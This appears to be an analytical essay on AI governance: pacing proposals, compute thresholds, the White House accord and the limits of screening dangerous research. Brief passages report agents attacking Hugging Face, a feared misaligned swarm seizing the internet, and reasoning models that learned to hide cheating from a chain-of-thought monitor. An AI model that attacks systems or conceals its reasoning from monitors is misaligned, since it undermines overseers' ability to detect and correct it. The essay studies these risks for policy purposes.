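The more damage a single violation could do, the more completely governments must slow a technology. Bostrom thought imperfect rules were good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer but not for self-replicating nanobots, because one breach could wipe out humanity. If the argument for extinction risk is right, superintelligence is in the same category as nanobots. Bostrom was also pessimistic about watertight bans only for technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Training a frontier model now depends on both, so by his test it should be easier to restrict than the AI people imagined in 2002.

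Bostrom did not draw that conclusion about superintelligence, which he wanted early because it could reduce other risks and humanity would have to face its dangers eventually anyway. This view is close to McGinnis's fifth premise. For nanotechnology, he went much further than subsidies. He thought force might be justified, as a last resort, against a state that refused to join a temporary, monitored limit on machines that could build destructive nanobots. Differential development can therefore lead to very different policies, depending on which technologies people consider protective.

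Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later adapted the idea, calling for "differential intellectual progress", in which wisdom and the understanding of risks grow faster than technological power. Toby Ord's version put more emphasis on speeding up protective technologies, which he suggested may be possible even where people cannot prevent the risky ones.

### Defensive acceleration

The best-known current version comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In late 2023 he published the essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025) developed the idea further in *d/acc*. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration.

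Buterin wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give an early warning. Pocket devices test the air for the virus, and within weeks hospitals everywhere should be able to make a vaccine from open instructions. Good ventilation has already slowed the spread. The disease dies out even though only 60 per cent of people wear masks and stay at home when they should.

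Buterin insists on decentralisation, unlike McGinnis, who trusted the United States to develop military AI responsibly. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to be at fault if superintelligence causes a disaster, and he expects governments to exempt their armed forces from safety rules. A programme run by the strongest state might therefore fund the danger he fears.

Buterin's first essay offered no specific way to slow dangerous AI beyond vague appeals not to build it. One criticism he found especially convincing was that defensive technologies may not be ready in time if superintelligence is only a few years away, so governments would have to "slow down the bad" as well. In 2025 he answered that he would start with legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90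 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

One way to do this would be to put a component in industrial AI chips that lets them run only if they receive weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not favour one country. Consumer computers would be exempt.

On these figures, cutting compute would work better for a short pause than a long one. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, developers would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about 2.1 years and a 99 per cent cut in about 4.2 years. Progress might well be slower with so few chips for experiments, but Buterin's plan would mainly allow time for other work, and he does not claim that it would do more.

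In January 2026 Buterin also set aside 16,384 ether of his own, worth about $45 million, for open and secure technology, including operating systems, hardware and biotechnology, according to TodayOnChain. ForkLog describes the aim as a full set of software and hardware whose security outsiders can verify. This could make computers harder for criminals or AI systems to attack, but it is not alignment research. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki (2026) argues that the movement still lacks capital and a good way to identify which projects actually reduce harm. The second problem may be harder to fix, because extra money does little for a funder who cannot tell which defences work.

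### The Institute for Progress and "pacing"

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded with a report. The institute finds good evidence that AI systems are taking over more AI research, but is much less sure how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. In a shorter version of the report, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks.

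They therefore want the government to prepare without slowing anything yet. Experts would define thresholds at which automated research becomes too risky. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research, protection for society or useful applications of existing models. Capabilities might still improve faster than they do today.

Most of the 23 recommendations concern preparation, and several would need public money. The institute gives costs for only some of them.

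| Proposal | Main instrument | Cost given |
|---|---|---|
| A larger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body | Agency budget | At least $84 million a year |
| An early-warning system for new pathogens | Agency budget | $80 million a year |
| A cluster for building and testing verification tools | Shared compute | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars |
| A highly secure data centre for sensitive models | Public compute | $37–50 million for a trial version, $277–345 million for a larger one |
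| Verification research through the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation | Grants and contracts | None |
| Competitions to solve verification problems | Prizes, largely from philanthropists | None |
| Antiviral drugs that work against many viruses | Purchase commitments | None |

McGinnis rejected a treaty partly because nobody could verify compliance, and he treated that as a reason to fund friendly AI instead. The Institute for Progress would fund research to make verification possible, which would make restrictions more practical if it succeeded. The institute says that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification, and it cites Project Vela, a US defence programme to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

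The institute also wants to slow Chinese developers immediately, through tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It thinks these could raise the American advantage in compute from tenfold to well over a hundredfold. This would answer McGinnis's worry about restraint, because American companies with a larger lead could be careful with less risk of being overtaken. The controls might also make China less willing to cooperate on the shared rules that the institute recommends.

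The plan is least developed on what would happen at a threshold. The report does not settle what the government would offer a company to give up its most valuable research, and a company close to automating its own work might refuse even a very large sum. The plan also has to distinguish risky automated research from the safer kind, the same identification problem that troubled McGinnis.

### What each kind of subsidy pays for

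Grants pay researchers before they produce results, so they suit problems like alignment, where nobody can describe the solution in advance. They fail when reviewers cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, or when applicants relabel capabilities research as safety research. Useful work can also collapse when a grant ends. Romanutti (2026), in *This Is Fine (Until the Grant Runs Out)*, gives the example of libp2p, networking software that many projects rely on, including several Ethereum programs. Its developers had to appeal for help as their money ran short. A free tool for testing AI models could easily face the same problem.

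Prizes pay only for success, so the funder does not have to choose a team in advance, but they need a goal that judges can measure. The Institute for Progress thinks some verification problems qualify, such as using a data centre's power consumption to identify what kind of task its chips are running. It also suggests a larger contest in which teams receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win money for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one.

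A prize can fail because capable teams cannot afford to work unpaid, so the larger contest would include a research budget. It can also reward the wrong thing. The AI system in Finke's example passed a long test and then failed an open challenge, so a prize for passing the test would have gone to a system that was not secure. McGinnis's doubts about a prize for friendly AI therefore still seem justified, but they do not apply to every smaller problem.

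In a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. This is useful for an antiviral drug against a future pandemic, since there may be no customers until the pandemic starts. Suppose development costs $200 million and has a one-in-four chance of success. A company needs a profit on sales of at least $800 million, before development costs, to break even on average. If it thinks there is only an even chance that a future government will keep the promise, it needs $1.6 billion. Commitments fail when companies do not believe them or when officials specify the wrong product. They are also a poor way to pay for basic research, which may not lead to anything a government can buy.

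Public compute gives researchers access to chips they could not afford. The Institute for Progress wants shared hardware for people who build verification tools, and would let CAISI subsidise compute for alignment teams inside AI companies. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, nearly four times the yearly budget the institute wants for CAISI. Public compute does little good if a field is short of ideas or skilled people. A company might also accept subsidised chips for its alignment team and move its own chips to capabilities research, in which case the subsidy would speed up the work it was supposed to counterbalance.

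A tax credit lowers a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on approved research. With a 20 per cent credit, a company that spends $10 million on safety research pays $2 million less tax. Officials do not have to choose projects, but the law must define safety research clearly enough for a tax inspector to recognise it. Companies would have an incentive to stretch that definition. An ordinary credit is also worth nothing to a university or start-up that owes no tax. Much of the money may go to work that would have happened anyway. If the company would have spent $8 million without the credit, the government gives up $2 million to obtain $2 million of extra research. The Institute for Progress's recommendations do not include a tax credit for safety research.

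## The case for regulating models and their use while leaving research free

Many people oppose banning AI research, including work on better algorithms, but doubt that subsidies alone are enough to manage AI's risks. Some would regulate the largest models and how fast companies build new ones. Others doubt that AI threatens human survival, or think nobody knows enough about the threat to legislate against it, and would rather help society withstand any harm AI does.

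### How existing laws pick out the largest models

Legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which powerful models a law covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the American one in about 290.

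Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can know in advance what the finished model will be able to do. The law professor Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defends thresholds on different grounds. In 2023 she and two colleagues proposed that developers register any model larger than the largest then available. That threshold marked the limit of what the government knew, and she did not claim that danger began there.

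Fixed thresholds become outdated. *Radical Optionality*, by the lawyers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026), shows this with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its state-of-the-art R1. The American laws now in place have the same problem. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model after about two years, and neither law would cover it.

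Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define the covered models and update the definition. They admit that this gives unelected officials power over an important industry, and that start-ups like the certainty of a number in the statute. They think Congress and the White House could limit the first problem by supervising the agency and keeping its powers narrow.

### What the laws require

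Developers of models above the European threshold must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A Code of Practice explains these duties in detail. Companies that follow it write a framework explaining how they manage risk, and then a report on how each model complies with the framework. They send some of this material to the regulator, the European AI Office.

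California requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a similar framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. New York's law is similar but allows 72 hours. Winter and Bullock observe that the state laws mostly make companies publish what the leading ones already wrote voluntarily. They consider this a sensible start and would add auditors to check whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. California does not require such an audit.

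These laws leave research almost untouched. The European Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, as well as models used only for scientific research. None of the three laws requires a company to get a permit to train a model, or to tell anyone if it finds a much cheaper way to train one. California's law does cover some activity inside companies. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send the state regular summaries, but the state cannot order them to stop.

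Some people would require only disclosure from developers. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball drafted a federal law that would make developers describe their safety testing and how they intend their models to behave. It would also suspend several kinds of state AI law for three years. Ball stressed that his draft did not regulate AI development, and he relied on the courts to compensate people for harm. Courts can do that only if someone survives to sue and the company can pay, so his proposal suits ordinary accidents much better than the risk of extinction.

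### Building state capacity first

Winter and Bullock think governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to write good ones later. They see a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. But an agency needs years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and obtain flexible legal powers, so one that waits until the danger is plain will probably be too late.

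They oppose a law prohibiting AI research, partly because research would continue in authoritarian states and restraint by democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely. They add that powerful AI could itself prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so even a small chance of extinction is not enough by itself to justify a ban. Governments also have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once.

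The point about authoritarian states is weaker against MIRI's draft treaty, which would bind China from the start. Winter and Bullock answer that such a treaty has no realistic chance of adoption in the near future, and that their measures deserve support in the meantime even from people who want one.

Most of those measures concern information. Companies would report test results and security precautions confidentially to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed such a rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Employees would get legal protection for reporting serious dangers even if nobody had broken a law. California's new protections cover only staff who assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. Governments could also pass "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs.

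Winter and Bullock argue that, with so much at stake, a measure would be worth paying for even if it had a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Supporters of a ban also argue from small probabilities of enormous losses. Winter and Bullock treat the two cases differently because their measures cost tax money, whereas a ban would deprive society of the benefits of AI. The distinction is fair, but their plan still requires governments to recognise when to act. Somebody has to choose the trigger for an if-then rule in advance, which takes some of the foresight that they think regulators lack. A badly chosen trigger would harm innovation less than a badly chosen ban, but it might bring the rule into force too late.

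### "Pacing the Frontier"

The Institute for Progress was responding to the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter launched on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures.

According to Fortune (2026), the letter's signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress deliberately. They asked only for help in developing those tools and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, did not call for a stop or a pause. A person could therefore sign the letter while believing that nobody should slow down yet.

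Dario Amodei, one of the signatories and the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had changed his mind because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

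Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn enough from models that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter of a long ban could reply that, by the same reasoning, researchers may learn little about a superintelligence from today's models.

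Amodei's plan would let training continue. First, each company would admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access similar to that of employees, to check its training methods as well as its finished models. Some bank supervisors already work this way inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which would require some government help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, though Amodei expects compliance to be hard to verify.

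In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race. This is a good reason to distrust a purely voluntary scheme, but a weaker objection to Amodei's full plan, since he wanted governments to make other companies admit evaluators too.

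### The White House accord

The US government responded with a voluntary scheme. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports.

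The promise covers training, so it applies to unreleased models, but it sets no limit on what a company may train. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. It also has no legal force, and Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

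The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this flexibility. It suggests that the accord may have some force because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The commission's powers would be a poor substitute for either, since this kind of enforcement would not reach companies that never signed.

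### Dangerous work before release

A rule that applies when a company releases a model would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which involved unreleased models. A company might also use an unreleased model to build a much more capable one, or thieves might steal it. Yet much regulation concentrates on release. In June 2026, for example, Trump signed an order providing for a 30-day government review of frontier models before they reach the public, after industry resisted a draft that allowed 90 days, as PPC Land reported.

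Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't stop the model from escaping its developer's control.

Supporters of regulating models reply that the rules can start earlier without restricting research in general. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain both the development and the release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Existing laws and proposals differ greatly in how far they do this.

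| Law or proposal | What applies before release | What outsiders can stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP; most research and testing is exempt | Sale of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Risk assessments for internal use, with summaries for the state | Nothing |
| Hadfield's registry | Possibly registration of models for internal use | Sale and commercial use of the model |
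| White House accord | Monitoring during training, with an outside auditor | Nothing |
| Amodei's November proposal | Risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a waiting period | Training and use of the model |

Hadfield's registry would require customers, as well as developers, to check that a model is registered. A foreign company would find it hard to sell an unregistered model, and the government could halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration. She leaves open whether the duty should extend to purely internal use.

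Amodei gave a fuller answer on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı* (2026) adds that government bodies or licensed testers would examine models for threats to national security, and that the authorities could halt the training or use of a highly capable model that fell short of safety standards. It also reports that a new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training before it could help make later models more capable, with narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests.

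The waiting period comes close to a rule on research, because it restricts the tools researchers may use while leaving them free to choose their questions. Suppose that building the next model takes 120 days of research with the old model's help, and that the new model would double the speed. Without a waiting period, the company finishes in 60 days. With a 90-day wait, it does three quarters of the work at the old speed and the rest in 15 days, so it finishes in 105. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *W* days adds

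*W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days,

provided the old model could not have finished the job within the wait. The delay is therefore small while AI contributes little and approaches the full 90 days as *s* grows. A 90-day wait would also allow no more than about four generations a year in which each new model helps to build the next.

The rule would not stop people from finding better algorithms on their own or with older models. Somebody would also have to distinguish the exempt safety work from capabilities research. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version of the rule, and six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have had employee-like access there since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

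The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of these ideas but doubts that they will bind a company that wants to evade them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that companies could easily manipulate risk reports, and claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 but treats another as the real one. He also writes that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, in order to protect their trade secrets. This seriously weakens Amodei's reply, because evaluators cannot rule out dangerous work in parts of a company they are not allowed to see.

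Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every country paused together. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone, and finds no explanation of why he thinks safe development is possible. Representative Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants superintelligence banned.

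### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the premise behind all these plans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control. They expect AI to follow the same path because a new method has no economic effect until somebody turns it into a product and organisations learn to use it. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

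Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a very capable system can do little harm if people limit its permissions, monitor it and keep the means to shut it down. They think the paperclip story implausibly assumes that people would hand enormous power to a machine that has not proved reliable in less important jobs. In an earlier essay, they argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to justify costly policies, because nobody has past cases or an accepted theory from which to calculate it.

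Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning rules that keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such rules would need ever harsher enforcement because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. The rules would also make society depend on a few companies, any of which could fail. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society in advance to absorb harm and recover. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would put much of the defence elsewhere, such as in email filters. They also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Winter and Bullock recommend many of the same measures, although they take the possibility of a sudden transformation much more seriously.

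Hadfield thinks AI will not be a normal technology, because she expects it to disrupt the methods governments use to regulate everything else. AI research poses a more specific difficulty, because an AI company can use a new model the day it finishes training, while hospitals and factories may take decades to adopt AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. Coding is only part of research, and experiments still need chips and time, but slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not slow the use of AI in AI research.

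Narayanan and Kapoor have partly accepted the point. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with three of the people who wrote a well-known scenario about runaway AI, both sides agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed systems with very general abilities. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company, would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore address the worry about unreleased models through transparency and monitoring, without banning the research.

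They could describe the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary computer security failure, with ordinary remedies such as better isolation and tighter permissions. The damage was small and other companies can learn from it, which is how resilience should work. Amodei draws the opposite lesson because he expects the next swarm to be more capable. Resilience is a sound policy for accidents that a society survives, so this dispute depends largely on whether smaller accidents will come first and whether companies will act on them.

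### LeCun and the case for open research

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hadfield uses their disagreement to show how little consensus governments can rely on. Hinton and Bengio are sure that AI poses an existential risk, while LeCun is sure that such fears are ridiculous and that regulation will hold back innovation.

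LeCun would regulate products and leave research alone. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive and would help large companies keep out competitors. He has compared rules against superintelligence to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had designed one. Engineers made jets safe by improving them over decades. He also believes that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, but that a different design, with safeguards built into its goals, eventually will.

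The case for openness is partly about safety. When developers publish their methods and models, outside researchers can look for faults, and no single company or government controls the technology. Hadfield's account of the industry gives this some support, because academics cannot reproduce the largest models and the public knows mostly what companies choose to disclose. But she wants companies to disclose information to the government confidentially, and does not ask them to publish everything.

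Winter and Bullock think that opposition to all regulation usually depends on an unstated belief that AI will not become very powerful. Few people would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, however much they dislike bureaucracy. LeCun states his belief openly. But if he is right that human-level AI needs a new design, rules that cover only large models and products could miss the decisive experiment, just as chip limits could.

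LeCun answers that such a design would not reach human level overnight. Its first versions would be about as clever as a rat or a cat, and engineers would correct their faults as they improved them. This is reasonable if progress is gradual, and open publication would then let more people help correct the faults. But if one experiment produced a large jump, publishing it would give everyone the method before anyone had learned to control the result.

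## Can regulators tell which AI research is dangerous?

Dertouzos and Hughes both doubted that anyone could clearly define dangerous research in advance. Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty tries to define it in legal language, so it's possible to test how well that definition would work.

### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII applies only to research that would materially advance the world towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues list four kinds:

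1. better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
2. methods of training across many scattered sites that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute limits;
3. advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
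4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The exemption for particular applications also covers drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. It applies only if the research does not advance general cognitive abilities.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research while their government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could do "prohibited" research, and states could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The division would also answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and redraw them as the technology changed. Scher and colleagues compare it to the American agency that decides which nuclear information is secret.

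The two chip categories are fairly easy to apply, because engineers know when they are designing an AI chip. The first category is much harder to apply, because it depends on how large an effect the research will have, and the draft does not put a number on "significantly" or "dramatically". The commentary on the article is also broader than the article itself, stating that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including better ways of running finished models.

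The difference between the two versions matters because small improvements compound. Scher and colleagues worry about algorithms becoming three times as efficient every year. Ten improvements of 12 per cent each in a year would produce that gain (1.12¹⁰ ≈ 3.1). None of the ten is dramatic, so a reviewer who followed the article's wording might approve them all, and the compute limits would erode at the rate the research rules are supposed to prevent. A reviewer who followed the commentary would stop all ten, along with every other project that might have made training slightly more efficient.

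The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website puts the broad version into the treaty text. It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models, including network designs, data selection and training algorithms, if it raises capabilities or efficiency. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The newer text would restrict less harmless work, but it would require the reviewer to predict more.

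### Three hard cases

An optimiser is the rule by which a training process adjusts a model's parameters. In 2024 the programmer Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced one called Muon and demonstrated it on small models. The Chinese company Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as the usual optimiser to train a language model equally well. If efficiency improves threefold each year, halving the compute equals about seven and a half months of progress. The newer draft leaves the Research Controls division to decide whether such a gain is "dramatic", while the earlier one explicitly lists optimisers and would restrict Muon whatever the size of the gain. A reviewer in 2024 would also have had to guess whether the gain would hold in larger models, since such gains often do not.

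ESM3, a model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, designs new proteins for medicine and other uses, so it seems to fall safely under the exemption for applications. But it is built much like a language model, with 98 billion parameters, and its developers could easily have found a training trick that also worked on text. Under the division, they could publish the proteins and keep the trick secret, though other biologists would then have trouble reproducing the work. ESM3's training also took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the draft's absolute limit, so the training run would need a special exception under one article even though another exempts the research.

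The third case is an interpretability tool, which helps researchers understand what happens inside a model. None of the four categories plainly covers it, and most people on every side want more of this work. In 2022, however, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that notice a repeated pattern and continue it. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on induction heads to work out why a rival to the transformer was worse at language. They then built an improved version of the rival, and a hybrid of that version and the transformer generated text faster than a standard transformer. Article VIII could handle this sensibly by leaving the tool unrestricted and restricting the new network. But once the tool is public, a covert project can use it to build a better network.

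### Would a reviewer have caught the breakthroughs?

Another test is to apply the rule to research that turned out to matter. In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They claimed that it translated English into German better than any previous system and set a record for translation into French after three and a half days of training on eight chips. They hoped to extend it to images, audio and video. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer a year later.

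A reviewer in 2017 could see that the transformer was efficient but could hardly have known that it would become the basis of general-purpose AI. No such AI existed, and the paper was mostly about translation, which looks like an exempt application. The broad rule in the commentary would have covered it. But a month earlier, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook had published a different translation network that also beat Google's previous system and ran about ten times as fast. Its claims were just as impressive, so a reviewer judging by claims would have had to stop both papers, even though Facebook's had far less influence.

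The same month, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and the system learned to do what they preferred. The researchers claimed to have trained simulated robots and game-playing programs this way, with people judging less than 1 per cent of what the systems did. In one example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after about an hour of human effort. The work was partly meant to improve safety, since people often cannot write down exactly what they want a machine to do.

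In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. Human judges preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, trained with a similar method, came out that November and set off the commercial race that worries supporters of a ban. A review board assessing the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which helped develop the method, would probably have welcomed it as safety research. The board might have foreseen more useful products, since the paper's first sentence is about getting systems to interact usefully with the world, but it probably wouldn't have foreseen a race. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, has defended the research, partly because he thinks others would soon have found similar improvements.

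The most recent of these breakthroughs is reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek took an important step in February 2024, when it published a mathematics paper that introduced a memory-saving training algorithm. The algorithm raised a small model's score on a standard set of problems from about 47 to 52 per cent, a modest gain in one subject. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that the same algorithm had raised a much larger model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 16 to 71 per cent. OpenAI had already announced a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said that its performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning.

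Recognising o1's importance took no unusual foresight, because OpenAI announced it. However, OpenAI did not publish the method, so a reviewer would have needed access to the company's unpublished work. A reviewer who saw only DeepSeek's first paper would have had to predict the method's later importance from a gain of five percentage points. Dangerous research therefore seems to become easier to recognise as it gets closer to a powerful general-purpose system. This favours rules on the late stages of development, such as those Amodei proposes, over relying on a review board to catch the original idea. However, this conclusion rests on only three examples, all of them famous because they succeeded.

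### Dual use in both directions

Research is dual-use when people can use the same result for good or harm. In biology, the two uses are usually medicine and weapons. In AI, the more common problem is that the same work can be both safety research and capabilities research.

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of a safety method that improved products. An assistant that does what its users want is better aligned, at least in a weak sense, and easier to sell. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to fund this kind of safety work. This overlap between safety and usefulness also makes it hard for a regulator to exempt safety research without exempting much capabilities research.

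Capabilities research has helped safety too. Reasoning models usually write out their steps before they answer, and Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that a second AI model that read those steps could catch much more cheating than one that saw only the first model's actions. The monitoring worked because the steps often included explicit plans to cheat. But when the researchers used the monitor's verdicts in training, the reasoning model learned to cheat without revealing its plans in the steps. A ban on reasoning research in 2023 would have prevented both the more capable models and this unexpected way of supervising them.

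A regulator could judge research by its purpose instead of its effects. This would help in some cases, such as a project whose stated aim is to evade inspection. But Christiano's paper was partly meant to improve safety and the transformer was meant to improve translation, so purpose would have been a poor guide to the danger of two of the three breakthroughs. Applicants would also learn to state purposes that regulators approve.

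### Screening 100,000 papers

Even an accurate reviewer will raise many false alarms if dangerous research is rare. Suppose that researchers produce 100,000 AI papers a year, of which 50 are dangerous. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the dangerous papers and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. They catch 45 and miss 5. They also flag 5 per cent of 99,950 harmless papers, which is about 5,000. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged papers is dangerous:

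45 ÷ (45 + 4,998) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

For even half of the flagged papers to be dangerous, reviewers could wrongly flag only 45 harmless ones, or about one in 2,200. These numbers are illustrative, and the 90 per cent detection rate is generous, since reviewers would probably have missed the transformer and human feedback. The table adds three variations, two of which cover a single high-risk field with 2,000 papers, 40 of them dangerous.

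| Method | Dangerous papers caught | Dangerous papers missed | Harmless papers flagged or stopped | Share of these papers that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything once | 45 | 5 | About 5,000 | 0.9% |
| Review flagged papers again, equally accurately | About 40 | About 10 | 250 | 14% |
| Review only the high-risk field | 36 | 14 | 98 | 27% |
| Prohibit the high-risk field | 40 | 10 | 1,960 | 2% |

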